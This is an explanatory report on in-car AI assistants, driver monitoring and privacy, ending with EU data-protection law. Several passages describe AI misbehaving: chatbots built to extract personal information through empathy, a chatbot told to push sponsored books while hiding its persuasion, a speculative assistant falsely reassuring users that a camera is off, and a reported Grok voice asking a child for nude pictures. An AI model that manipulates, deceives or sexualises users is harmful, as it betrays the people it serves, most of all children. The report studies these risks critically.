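| Usefulness | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Engagement | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Stress | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The assistant used the same software throughout, so its answers were probably about equally good in both halves. Drivers still trusted the answers much more when they could see a face. But in the parked car, seeing the robot barely changed how accurate people thought the speech recognition was.

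The interviews help explain the ratings. A nervous driver said that when she squeezed past a queue of cars outside a shopping centre, NOMI made her feel fairly secure, much as her boyfriend does when he sits beside her. Another compared it to a pet or a child that doesn't bother you. A third said that once he could picture the assistant, he started to feel attached to it.

The size of the improvement is doubtful because every driver had the robot hidden first and visible second. By the second half, drivers had had more practice with the car, and taking the blanket off the robot made it fairly obvious what the researchers hoped to find. Half of the drivers should have started with the robot visible. Bond and colleagues did vary the order in their simulator study, where neither assistant had a face. Drivers felt more emotional trust in the ChatGPT-based assistant than in the scripted one, but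 their cognitive trust, which is based on judging someone reliable, was not significantly higher.

Ten people from one country are also a small sample, and half an hour is too short for the novelty to wear off. They tried an older version of NOMI that could not remember earlier conversations. One driver asked for a longer memory, which NIO has since added. The longer memory should make NOMI a better companion, but it also gives the company more data to store.

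### Privacy worries that came up after prompting

Li and colleagues asked all 30 participants whether they had any concerns about an assistant like NOMI, without mentioning privacy. Only a few brought up privacy, surveillance or data security, and some others worried about distraction. One man said he would cover the camera if there was one.

The DiDi driver said voice monitoring in his car already made him careful about what he said, and that a robot would make him more concerned. He was also one of NOMI's keenest fans and wanted to buy one for his home, so people can both enjoy an assistant and distrust it. He probably can't refuse DiDi's monitoring and keep the work, and if he added a robot, his passengers would have two systems listening to them.

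The researchers then interviewed people a second time and reminded them of things they had said during the tests. One man had joked at first that robots were not as horrible as the Terminator. The interviewer reminded him that he had said a contact's name aloud to make a call, and asked whether he worried about a leak. He then thought of his home address and the places he often visits, and said a leak would be very dangerous for women and elderly people who live and drive alone. Asked whether a robot changed the risks, he said its cute appearance might make him want to talk, lower his guard and reveal private details without noticing.

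The interviewer had suggested the first risk and responded to his answers with "Perfect" and "Wonderful", so the interview may have prompted some of these concerns. The exchange is poor evidence of how worried drivers are, but better evidence that people quickly understand the risks when given an example from their own conversation. His remark about lowering his guard is a guess, since the study did not measure how much anyone disclosed.

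### Do people tell a friendly machine more?

Bond and colleagues counted what drivers said to their ChatGPT-based assistant, leaving out replies to its remarks about events on the road. Only 18 of 251 instances were personal, and 14 of those were small talk, such as asking whether the assistant enjoyed its job. The other four were thoughts and observations such as "I'm just tired right now." The study's 40 drives lasted about 15 minutes each, or about 10 hours in total, which works out to about 1.8 personal remarks per hour. At that rate, a driver would make about 540 in 300 hours, most of them trivial. The actual number could be lower once the novelty wears off, or higher outside an experiment.

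The largest experiment on disclosure, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 502 people to text chatbots with one of four styles. One was an ordinary chatbot. The researchers set up the other three to collect personal information by asking bluntly, by helping first and then asking, or by offering empathy and reassurance.

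People told the empathetic chatbot significantly more than the ordinary one, trusted it just as much and rarely gave it false details. But the ordinary chatbot seldom asked for personal information, so much of the difference may have come from how often each one asked. The other two chatbots asked about as often as the empathetic one and collected more, but they seemed riskier to people, who gave them more false answers. In this experiment, empathy made people more comfortable with being asked.

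Experiments with robots have had mixed results:

- In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), a robot asked people questions designed to get them to open up. They said more, and went into more depth, when it also showed that it was listening actively.
- Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort pipe fittings beside a chatty industrial robot arm. People disclosed more to a version that revealed little about itself than to one that shared invented experiences.
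- *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) compared health chatbots with different faces. Non-human faces seemed to have little effect. A human face may have increased disclosure, whereas earlier research had found that it reduced it.

People are therefore more likely to confide in an assistant because it asks questions and responds well to their answers, as those built on language models can, than because it has a cute face.

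Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, found that people talked about much the same topics to a human, a humanoid robot and a smart speaker. Earlier studies the paper reviews suggest that people share less with a machine than with a person in a single session, but open up more to a robot over repeated conversations. Most experiments last less than an hour, while a car owner may talk to the same assistant for years.

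### Does friendliness weaken consent?

The ethical objection to companion-like assistants can be set out in four steps:

1. A friendly assistant leads people to disclose more.
2. The company behind it benefits from what they disclose.
3. People in the car cannot see how the design affects them or what the company gains.
4. Consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, so their consent to the data collection is weaker than it looks.

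The first step is plausible for assistants that listen and ask questions, but doubtful for faces alone. The second depends on the company. Conversations can help it improve its models or personalise its services, but a carmaker that processes speech in the car and then deletes it gains little from a driver's confession, except perhaps the driver's loyalty. The third step has good support, because people trusted Zhan and colleagues' empathetic chatbot as much as the ordinary one, and few of the people interviewed about NOMI thought of privacy unprompted.

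Even if all three are true, friendliness alone doesn't invalidate consent. People tell hairdressers about their divorces partly because hairdressers are friendly, and nobody considers this a violation. But a hairdresser doesn't keep a transcript for 18 months, and the customer has a fair idea of what the hairdresser gains from the conversation. The objection is much stronger when a friendly assistant also stores conversations for a long time. A carmaker could answer most of it by deleting the conversations, without removing the companion.

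Defenders of these assistants can point out that companionship is valuable in itself. Drivers' stress ratings fell by half a point when NOMI was visible, although the fixed order of conditions makes that figure unreliable. Bond and colleagues found no change in negative mood, but people drove more steadily with the ChatGPT-based assistant. Comfort could matter a lot to someone who is afraid to drive alone at night, and the company can provide it without keeping what the driver says.

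A friendly assistant might also help protect privacy. One participant in the NOMI study said that people may ignore a privacy reminder from an ordinary voice assistant because it seems like a cold machine, but might listen to a robot. Nobody has tested this with NOMI. One worthwhile experiment would be to have the robot offer to delete a conversation after someone mentions an illness.

The same trust would make a false reassurance more convincing. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026), a workshop paper on assistants in automated cars, notes that human-like features increase people's trust and make the car seem more intelligent, even though the assistant is separate from the driving system. People may make a similar mistake about privacy and believe a likeable assistant that wrongly tells them the camera is off.

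### Sponsored suggestions

An assistant that people trust can also influence what they buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this with 2,012 regular readers of e-books, who each chose a book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

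| How people chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 39 people in every 100, compared with the search engine. Fewer than one in four of those it tried to persuade noticed any bias. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, which is discouraging because labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising. Putting sponsored books first had little effect on its own, so a rule about the order of results would miss most of the influence, which came from what the chatbot said about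 the books.

The harm in this experiment was small. When offered a dollar instead of their book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep it as the others. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched to the dollar. But a driver could lose more than a dollar by going to an expensive charging station or repair shop.

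The experiment did not involve cars. The effect could be stronger there, because a driver who asks for somewhere to eat may hear only one or two suggestions and shouldn't be reading labels on a screen. It could also be weaker, because drivers care about distance and price, which are easier to judge than whether they will enjoy a book.

Personal information could make the persuasion more effective. If a driver says "I'm just tired right now", an assistant could suggest a coffee at a café that pays for recommendations. Stopping would be sensible, so the driver would have no reason to suspect an advert. Assistants are also gaining access to information beyond what drivers tell them. Bailey (2026) reports in *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox* that Tesla's Grok can now connect to a user's inbox, calendar and files.

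A carmaker could use the same techniques to get more data. It could have the assistant ask for permission to share recordings, in a familiar voice and when the driver is pleased with it, instead of showing a consent form on the screen. Regulators should pay at least as much attention to these requests as to restaurant recommendations, because one "yes" could cover years of conversations.

### Children's conversations with assistants

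Children may be an assistant's most enthusiastic users. A mother in the NOMI study said her kids love chatting with the voice assistant in her car. A father wanted NOMI to ask follow-up questions, because his three-year-old always wants to talk to him while he is driving. Such questions could make him a safer driver, but they also seem the most likely way for an assistant to draw out personal information, and a three-year-old has no idea what is private.

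Children can also reveal things about other people. In the example trip, the friend with cancer says nothing to the assistant, but if it asks the child about the day, the child may explain that the friend is ill and that they are all going to the hospital. Nobody knows how much more children disclose to a friendly assistant than to a plain one, since the studies by Zhan and colleagues and by Bond and colleagues included only adults.

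The best-known incident involving a child and an in-car assistant happened in Canada in October 2025, soon after Grok arrived in Teslas there. Farah Nasser was driving while her 12-year-old son talked to Grok. According to AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*, he first asked about the sugar in his sister's dessert and got a normal answer. He then switched to a voice called Gork, which the menu described as "lazy male", and discussed whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer. Nasser says the chatbot asked him to send nude pictures during that conversation.

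Nasser was driving, so she did not record the conversation. In a post quoted by Daily Hive, she said she sent the children indoors when they got home and tested Grok in the garage to see if it would happen again. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that the Canadian broadcaster CBC could not verify the original conversation. Her account is believable, since chatbots do make unprompted sexual remarks, but a single incident can't show how often this happens to children.

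Tesla did not answer CBC's questions, and xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Fortune (2026) reported in January that xAI gave the same response when asked about sexualised images made with Grok, so the reply was not a denial specific to Nasser's case.

According to MobileSyrup, the setting for explicit content was off, but so was the children's mode. Under Grok's policy, the service is not directed at children under 13, and younger teenagers need a parent's permission. This policy is hard to apply in a car, where the assistant may answer anyone who speaks, including a child who has never seen the terms. Nasser also objected to the label "lazy male", which did not indicate adult content. She said a description such as "R-rated" would have stopped her son from choosing it.

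Clearer labels would be easy to add, but they work only if a child obeys them or a driver notices them. Tesla could instead start the assistant in children's mode whenever the car detects a child, but this would use safety sensors for another purpose, and they might mistake a tall 12-year-old for an adult. It would be simpler to keep children's mode on by default and require an adult to enter a code before each trip to unlock voices such as Gork.

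## What drivers and passengers think about being monitored

In surveys, most people dislike the idea of carmakers collecting or sharing data about them. Yet in long interviews for studies published in 2026, many drivers and riders said it didn't bother them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys mostly ask about companies passing data on, while the interviews dealt more with being recorded. Attitudes also depend on who else is in the car and who owns it.

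### How companions and ownership change what feels private

Li and colleagues, a Canadian team, interviewed 18 people for an average of 100 minutes each. The team asked participants to imagine owning a car full of sensors and using it for family trips and occasional ride-hailing work, renting a car whose sensors were always on, and taking a ride-hailing trip. Participants considered each situation first as an owner and then as a non-owner.

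The participants were 22 to 34 years old, 13 of them were men, and all had driven in both China and Canada. The recruitment notice did not mention privacy, but the researchers described the possible privacy risks of each sensor during the interview. The study is therefore better evidence of why people worry about privacy than of how common that worry is.

Both owners and non-owners cared about who was in the car with them. They regarded a car as semi-private when driving alone. One man said he wouldn't feel comfortable taking a lunchtime nap in front of a camera he couldn't turn off, and he didn't want anyone recording his singing. Some participants became more cautious when they drove people they cared about, who might not know about the sensors.

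Several people minded sensors less when they were in a car with strangers than with friends or alone, because they already watched what they said around strangers and might need evidence in a dispute. For example, a ride-hailing driver refused to make a U-turn across a solid line, and his passenger complained about arriving late. After the driver played the company an audio recording, it decided not to penalise him.

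Some people accepted rides in cars with sensors only because of social pressure. Drivers also felt social pressure. One picked up a man he barely knew, who noticed the cabin camera and asked, "Are you monitoring me?" The driver reassured him without knowing whether the camera was recording. Another driver disliked safety alerts when he had passengers, because everyone in the car hears them and may judge his driving. If most drowsiness alarms are false, this is a real drawback of the technology.

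Some concerns mattered more to owners. Those who shared a car with another regular driver worried that this person could see or hear recordings of them. A woman who split her car loan with a roommate said she valued her private moments in the car and didn't want to know about his either. Owners also worried more when they thought the data described them accurately, and some felt that sharing the car protected them because it mixed their data with someone else's. One woman who had recently stopped sharing her car pointed out that if a sensor picked up smoke, anyone with the data could now tell that she was the smoker.

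Mixing people's data protects them less than these owners hoped. In the example trip to the cancer clinic, the owner looks ill because the friend's data is mixed with the owner's.

Non-owners worried more about people who weren't in the car. They were relaxed about a relative's car, partly because they assumed the relative controlled the data, which may not be true. One woman made personal calls and sang in her company car, where she often ate lunch, and didn't want her employer to know. Renters also thought about the next customer. One renter often found other people's phones in a rental car's Bluetooth list, sometimes under the owners' real names, and wondered what else a car might store.

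Time spent in the car also mattered. On a short ride, people can postpone a phone call or avoid sensitive subjects, but few can do this throughout a week-long rental. Some participants wore face masks in ride-hailing cars with cameras, and one had bought a cover for the camera in his own car. Most did little, because they didn't know where the sensors were and feared that disabling one would break something else.

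### Why many Tesla drivers and robotaxi riders were unconcerned

Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly drove cars with automated driving features. Twelve of them drove Teslas. Only three expressed specific concerns about privacy in their cars, and even those concerns were fairly abstract. One of the three was a privacy researcher, who worried mainly about parked Teslas recording passers-by. Another driver, who was not worried, said, "Maybe I should be but I'm not."

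Participants gave several reasons for accepting the monitoring. Most trusted the manufacturer to keep the data secure. Ten thought the company needed the data to improve its software. At least 13 compared the car with phones and websites that already collected information about them.

Many drivers justified the driver-facing camera with reasoning that applies to the road-facing cameras. A car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, but it can steer without knowing where the driver is looking. A better argument for the driver-facing camera is that it can check whether the driver is supervising the automated steering, but this justifies warning the driver, not sending images to the manufacturer.

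*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) found similar attitudes among 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had taken driverless taxis in China. Their experience ranged from one ride to more than 100. The interviews were held by voice call in October and November 2025 and averaged about 56 minutes.

Most riders were indifferent to the recording. Some said that surveillance was already everywhere or that their lives were too boring to monitor. Several felt that a camera intruded less than a human driver would. One reasoned that a driver might remember a conversation, whereas nobody would care what a single passenger did among tens of terabytes of data a day. That argument was more reassuring when a person had to watch the footage. Software can now transcribe speech and search it for a name, so the volume of data now gives a passenger little privacy.

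Riders who did worry mostly feared leaks. One woman accepted data collection as long as nobody disclosed or misused the data. A man thought the company should ideally store nothing from the cabin. Another wondered whether dispatch staff could watch the inside of any car at any time. Fear of leaks is also a reason to care about collection, because any recording a company keeps could leak.

### What larger surveys found

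Surveys with larger samples give a different impression, though many of their sponsors have an interest in the answers. Canadian Manufacturing's *U.S. survey shows that consumers would buy a car with less tech* reports figures from Kaspersky, which sells security software. Hoenig's *American Drivers Seek Control Over Their Car Data* presents a survey by Jerry, a car insurance comparison app. In Germany, *Vernetztes Fahren aus Verbrauchersicht* (2020) gives results from vzbv, the country's federation of consumer organisations, and the Bitkom (2025) survey comes from an association that represents the digital industry.

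The consulting firm Deloitte runs the largest of these surveys every year. Autocar Pro's *95% Indian Consumers Open to Paying for SDV Features* reports the Indian results from the 2026 edition, and Motor Finance Online reports Chinese and British results from the 2025 edition.

| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vzbv, late 2016 | 1,000 people in Germany, representative | Using data from connected cars for advertising | 81% against |
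| Bitkom, 2025 | 1,004 people in Germany | AI that detects tiredness or alcohol and, if necessary, advises against driving | At least 79% would welcome it |
| Kaspersky, 2023 | 2,000 US drivers | Carmakers sharing drivers' data with third parties | 72% uncomfortable |
| Jerry, 2024 | 1,300 US drivers, representative | Carmakers collecting data such as location history | 78% uncomfortable |
| Deloitte, late 2025 | About 28,500 people in 27 countries | Connected cars sharing data from personal devices | 73% concerned in India, the highest share |
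| Deloitte, late 2024 | More than 30,000 people in 30 countries | AI in cars | 77% accept it in China |

The two German surveys show how much the stated purpose matters. Bitkom's question named a benefit that almost everyone wants and did not mention a camera, a recording or a company that might receive it. The vzbv survey asked about advertising and got the opposite reaction, even though its questionnaire, *Connected Car nimmt Fahrt auf* (2020), introduced connected cars with useful examples such as traffic and roadworks information. In the same survey, 64% had little problem with companies using their data to improve digital services. But these answers are ten years old, and people may feel differently now that cars have more cameras and microphones.

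None of the questions in the table mentions a cabin camera or microphone. Deloitte notes that people in its 2026 survey were also concerned about sharing data from in-cabin cameras.

The Chinese figure is weak evidence about privacy, because people can like AI in cars and still object to recordings. In Deloitte's 2025 edition, 82% of people in India accepted AI in cars, and a year later India had the highest level of concern about data sharing of any country surveyed. The contrast between China and Britain may be smaller than it looks. Up to 74% of British drivers were convinced of the benefits or undecided, though Motor Finance Online calls them among the most sceptical in the world because 26% were unconvinced.

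### Why surveys and interviews give different answers

Small samples can't explain the whole difference. Three of Perry and Ammari's 16 drivers (19%) had specific concerns. If those drivers had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 43%, still far below the 78% in Jerry's survey.

They were not a random sample, though, because people who strongly object to a cabin camera are less likely to buy a Tesla or take a robotaxi. Both studies therefore probably included few such people. Age may matter too, since the robotaxi riders were all under 30. In Jerry's survey, younger drivers were less uncomfortable with carmakers collecting their location history, but 64% of Generation Z still objected, so age is at most a small part of the explanation.

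How the studies asked their questions probably matters more. Jerry and Kaspersky asked people how they felt about a particular practice, and it is easy to answer "uncomfortable". People who are asked an open question about life with a car have to think of the risks themselves, and few do. In the NOMI interviews, most people brought up privacy only after prompting. Li and colleagues explained the risks to their participants and heard many more concerns than Perry and Ammari did. Perry and Ammari acknowledge that their interviews may have underestimated concern, because people describe more specific worries when they consider detailed scenarios.

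Recent news can also affect survey answers. Jerry ran its survey in April 2024, a month after The New York Times reported that data from GM cars had reached insurers.

Surveys and interviews produce fairly similar results when they cover the same subject. The Tesla drivers accepted data collection but objected more to the idea of sharing, and several were unconcerned because they believed Tesla shared nothing. One had read the company's privacy agreement and found no mention of third parties. The robotaxi riders' fear of leaks is also a fear about where their data might end up. Many of these people would probably have told Kaspersky that they were uncomfortable with carmakers giving their data to other companies.

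### Is it a fair trade, resignation or ignorance?

People who accept monitoring may think the benefits are worth the loss of privacy, may believe they have no real choice, or may not know what the car collects. The first group needs little intervention from policymakers, the second needs a real choice, and the third needs information.

There is good evidence that people see monitoring as a fair trade when the benefit is safety or money. "When it comes to life or property safety, I'm more tolerant," one of Li and colleagues' participants said. Another let her insurer monitor her driving because she considered herself a responsible driver. One of the Tesla drivers thought the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far". *People Want & Expect Their Connected Cars to Act Like Smartphones* (Walford, 2026) describes a survey by the mobility company Verra Mobility, which found that most US drivers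 use connected services. This shows that they find the services useful, but not that they accept everything the carmaker does with the data.

Jerry's surveys provide the best evidence that people care about the terms on which their driving data is shared. Hoenig reports that 54% of drivers were open to letting their insurer monitor their driving in return for a lower premium, but 82% were uncomfortable with carmakers or data brokers selling their data to insurers to set premiums. These figures come from separate surveys, but if both are representative, at least 36% of drivers hold both views. The two views are consistent because drivers agree to the monitoring and get a discount in the first case, while the carmaker or data broker gets the money in the second.

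Perry and Ammari favour resignation as an explanation for why people accept monitoring. They draw on Draper and Turow, who argued that people want to control their data but give up because companies make it seem impossible. Some of the interviews fit this well. Drivers who wanted to test Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had to accept the cabin camera, which one called "non-negotiable". A privacy researcher among them was unhappy about this but agreed anyway. A robotaxi rider told Deng and He that he couldn't realistically opt out even if the recording made him uncomfortable.

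But resignation doesn't explain some of the other answers well. Several Tesla drivers trusted the company and were enthusiastic about the technology, which isn't how people usually talk about something they have given up fighting. Perry and Ammari suggest that emphasising the benefits may be a way of coping with powerlessness, though they concede that some participants may have made an informed choice. Their suggestion could be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since complaints and enthusiasm both count as signs of resignation.

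There is strong evidence that people know little about in-car monitoring, particularly what happens to the data after it is collected. Only 28% of the drivers in Kaspersky's survey had some idea what their car collected. One robotaxi rider thought the cabin camera was only for calls and didn't record. In Li and colleagues' study, some participants were surprised that anyone besides the owner could access a car's data, and several had subscribed to connected services without realising that insurers might use the data. Many of these participants were also less protective of their heart rate and breathing data than of video, unaware that these signals can reveal health conditions.

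Knowing more about data collection doesn't always make people worry, however. One Tesla driver wasn't concerned, even though he believed that his car revealed more about him than Google knew and noted that he could stop sharing his location on his phone but not in the car. The privacy researcher was the only participant who managed to get her data from Tesla. She was surprised by the detail, which included her speed second by second and when the doors opened. But a long table of speeds doesn't show a driver what an insurer could conclude from it, and she struggled to say how the data could harm her.

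The best explanation for people's acceptance of safety warnings is that they see them as a fair trade for being monitored. Much of people's lack of concern about where their data go comes from not knowing what happens to the data. Resignation fits the cases in which people disliked the monitoring but could not refuse it. The same person can respond in all three ways to different functions of the same car.

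An experiment could show better than more interviews whether people are resigned to monitoring, don't know what the car collects and shares, or consider the exchange fair. A carmaker could give randomly chosen owners a simple switch that stops the car from uploading cabin data without disabling any safety function, and show half of them a plain summary of what it had collected and who had received it. If people are resigned, many should use the switch even without the summary. If they don't know, the summary should make a large difference. If they consider the exchange fair, few in either group should use the switch, provided they would lose something such as a discount or personalised suggestions. People often leave settings alone out of habit, so the researchers should ask everyone to make a choice.

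### The camera in the borrowed Audi

A woman in the United States reacted much more strongly than the Tesla drivers when she found a camera in an Audi Q7 she was given while her own car was being repaired. She called the camera the "eye of Sauron", and a video of her complaint spread on X in July 2026.

Nobody has publicly confirmed who installed the camera in the Audi loaner, and Audi told Carscoops it was looking into the matter. Carscoops' *Woman Says Her Audi Loaner Came With An AI Camera* identifies it as a Lytx DriveCam, a product sold mainly to commercial fleets, and describes a large unit on the windscreen with cameras facing both the road and the occupants. Lytx does not list Audi among its partners, so the dealership most likely installed it. The case is therefore evidence about borrowed cars, not about the sensors Audi builds into its own.

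A woman lent an Audi with a camera system that records audio said she works in medicine and talks to patients by phone every day, which she could no longer do in the car. She said she would have paid $700 for a rental instead, according to The Daily Dot's *An Audi Loaner Car Came With a Camera System That Records Audio* (2026). Saying so afterwards is easier than paying, but it is still unusually strong evidence that she minded being recorded.

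A woman found a hidden AI camera in her rental car, and it's unclear how much it recorded. TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car* (2026) explains that fleet operators can set these cameras to record continuously or only after certain triggers. The woman had no way to know which setting applied.

According to TechSpot, people are usually assumed to consent by driving the car. The driver didn't know about the camera before she got in, so driving away would be poor evidence that she had agreed to it. Her patients had even less chance to agree. If she had taken a call over the car's speakers, the microphone could have recorded a patient who had never been near the car.

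The device's size may explain part of her reaction. A small built-in camera behind the steering wheel could watch a borrower just as closely without being noticed. People in the other studies may have been calm partly because the sensors were easy to forget.

### Who can agree for someone else?

Many people think whoever owns the car owns the data. Car owners in Li and colleagues' study often felt that passengers' data belonged to them, and felt responsible for protecting it. Non-owners tended to agree, and thought they should ask the owner before accessing data about themselves. In Jerry's survey, 96% of drivers said a car's owner should own all the data it generates.

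Most of those drivers were probably thinking of owners' rights against carmakers. But taken literally, their answer would entitle an owner to a recording of a friend's private conversation, and an abusive husband who owns the family car to a record of his wife's movements. Paying for a car is a poor reason to control information about everyone who rides in it, though it is a good reason to control the car's settings.

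A better rule is that adults can consent only for themselves. The friend in the example trip could agree to be recorded if the owner mentioned the recording before they set off and was willing to turn it off. But someone who needs a lift to a cancer clinic may not want to seem difficult by refusing.

Few monitoring functions need every passenger's agreement. A camera that sees only the driver's face does not involve passengers, and a belt sensor that gives a warning and keeps no record has almost no effect on anyone's privacy. Microphones and wide-angle cameras that store or send out what they capture are the difficult cases. If drivers had to ask every passenger on every trip, they would forget, and passengers would soon say yes without thinking. If these devices were off by default when the car had passengers, the driver would have to ask only when someone wanted to use them.

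A renter can also agree to being monitored, and can choose another company if they learn about the camera while booking. If they only learn about it at the counter after a long flight, they may have no other way to get home. The renter also can't agree for relatives who join the trip later. Employees have less freedom than renters because they could lose their job for refusing to drive a monitored company car. EU law has its own tests for when agreement counts as consent.

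Parents have to decide for young children. They have this authority so that they can look after the child, which makes decisions that benefit the child much easier to justify. Radar that detects a child left in a hot car clearly helps the child. Letting a company keep recordings of the child talking to improve its speech recognition mainly helps the company, and the child might object to it ten years later.

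Drivers often carry other people's children. A neighbour who takes three children to football practice may have accepted every setting in the car, but only on behalf of their own child. Older children also have their own views. A 15-year-old who doesn't want the car to record a conversation with a friend has much the same reasons as an adult would, and the friend's parents may not know about the recording.

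## How EU data protection law applies to cabin audio and video

In the EU, a company usually needs consent to take data out of someone's car, unless it needs the data to provide a service the person has requested. It also needs a legal basis for whatever it then does with any personal data. These rules work less well for passengers than for owners, because the person who set up the car makes most of the choices.

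### Two layers of rules

The first layer is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law best known for cookie banners. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's "terminal equipment", such as a phone or computer, or reads information already stored there. The rule covers all information, personal or not. It has two exceptions:

- The company needs access only to transmit a communication over a network.
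- Access is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

The second layer, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs one of six legal bases for processing. The most relevant here are consent, a contract with the person, and the controller's legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the person's own.

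Biometric data used to identify someone and health data both need a further condition under Article 9 of the GDPR. For an in-car assistant, this will usually be explicit consent, and a contract is not enough.

The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company accesses data stored in a connected car, and a carmaker cannot avoid this requirement by relying on another legal basis in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, makes this point in its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). For example, a carmaker that wants clips from cabin cameras to improve its software must get consent, however good its reasons, because the owner has not requested a service that needs the clips. If the owner asks for navigation, the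 car can send its location without separate consent.

Under the guidelines, a company that collected data for one purpose also needs fresh consent, or a specific law, to use them for another. For example, a carmaker may not give insurers data collected for maintenance so that they can profile drivers, unless the drivers agree. GM's sales of driving data would probably have broken this rule in the EU if, as the FTC alleged, some customers did not realise they had joined Smart Driver.

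Under the GDPR, consent must be specific to each purpose and as easy to withdraw as to give. The EDPB says a company cannot rely on consent from people who are unaware of the processing. The woman who borrowed the Audi would therefore not have consented under EU law just by driving it.

### What the law requires and what regulators recommend

The EDPB's guidelines are good evidence of how regulators will apply the law, but they do not bind the courts. In June 2026 the Board published a short checklist for companies, the EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), which mixes legal duties with the Board's own interpretation and advice. The table separates them:

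| Subject | What the law requires | What the EDPB adds |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | It must be free, specific, informed and easy to withdraw | A car is terminal equipment; people who refuse data collection must still be able to buy and drive it |
| Design | Companies must build in data protection and use protective default settings | Process data inside the car whenever possible |
| Login by face, voice or fingerprint | A condition under Article 9, usually explicit consent | Offer a key or PIN instead; keep the biometric template encrypted in the car; never store the raw data |
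| Information | Companies must tell people who is using their data, why and for how long | Show standard icons when the car is recording audio or location |
| Deletion | Companies must not keep data longer than necessary, and must often erase them on request | Provide a simple way to wipe the car before it changes hands |
| Risk assessment | Companies must assess processing that is likely to pose a high risk | Do this early in the design, even when the law does not require it |

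The most important interpretation is that a car is terminal equipment, because the ePrivacy rules would not otherwise apply. The legal definition covers equipment that connects, directly or indirectly, to a public telecommunications network to send, process or receive information. A car with its own mobile connection clearly meets this definition.

The rule against bundling consent with a sale follows from the requirement that consent be freely given. For the same reason, the EDPB says that an insurer offering a discount for monitored driving must also offer an ordinary policy. A carmaker would have similar trouble defending a requirement that drivers let it upload cabin images in order to use automated steering. It could more easily justify requiring the camera itself, if the camera checks that the driver is supervising the steering and the images stay in the car.

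The recommendation to use icons may be the most useful one for passengers. The friend in the example trip has never seen the owner's privacy settings but can see a light on the dashboard.

### Who is responsible for the data

Suppose the example trip is in the EU, in a car with Gemini. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) describe how several companies can be responsible for different uses of the same spoken words. Google would probably be the controller for answering the owner's request, because it decides how Gemini works. The carmaker would be the controller for any record of the conversation that it obtains for its own purposes. If the two companies decided the purposes and methods together, they would be joint controllers and would have to agree who handles requests from the people whose data they process.

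A supplier that transcribes speech on a carmaker's instructions is a processor, but it becomes a controller if it uses the recordings to improve its own product. A person who wants a conversation deleted may therefore have to contact more than one company, and the EDPB wants companies to explain clearly what each of them does.

The owner probably has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. Without this exemption, a parent would need a legal basis to let the family car store a child's favourite song. The exemption does not protect Google or the carmaker, so the friend would have rights against them but probably not against the owner. A ride-hailing driver who records passengers for work can't rely on the exemption, and neither can an employer who monitors company cars. The Board's vehicle guidelines leave most questions about employers to national labour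 law.

According to the EDPB, the exemption also covers some functions that process data only inside the car and under the user's control, such as a steering wheel that vibrates when the car crosses a white line. A drowsiness camera that warns the driver and sends no data out of the car seems similar. Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert point out in *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design* that the 2020 draft could be read to make drivers themselves controllers when an app sends data to the cloud. This would be strange, since drivers rarely know where an app sends data.

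### The example trip under EU law

| What the car picks up | Is ePrivacy consent necessary? | Likely GDPR basis |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request for directions | Not to answer it | Contract with the owner, plus an Article 9 condition if the clinic reveals health data |
| The same request, used to improve the assistant | Yes | The owner's consent |
| The friend's remark, after an accidental activation | Yes, and the friend has not given it | Probably none |
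| A question from the child | Not to answer it | A contract if national law allows, or a parent's consent |

The voice guidelines include an example similar to the owner's request, in which a passenger asks a car for the nearest petrol station. Answering is a service the user requested, so the first layer requires no consent. For someone with an account, the contract can cover recording, transcribing, interpreting and answering the request.

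The contract does not normally cover improving the assistant, because the assistant works without further improvement. The EDPB says users should have a separate choice about whether people may review and label their transcripts, and that profiling for advertising always needs consent. It also recommends deleting personal data once the assistant has answered, unless the company has a valid reason to keep them. If Google applied its default settings in the EU, it would need to justify the 18 months of storage and the use of conversations for training. Giving users a delete button would not be enough, because the company itself has to set a reasonable limit on storage.

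It is less clear whether a destination such as a cancer clinic is health data. The European Data Protection Board says an assistant may process sensitive data when it manages medical appointments. But people also go to cancer clinics to work, visit or deliver parcels. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a broad view of health data in its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment. It held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else.

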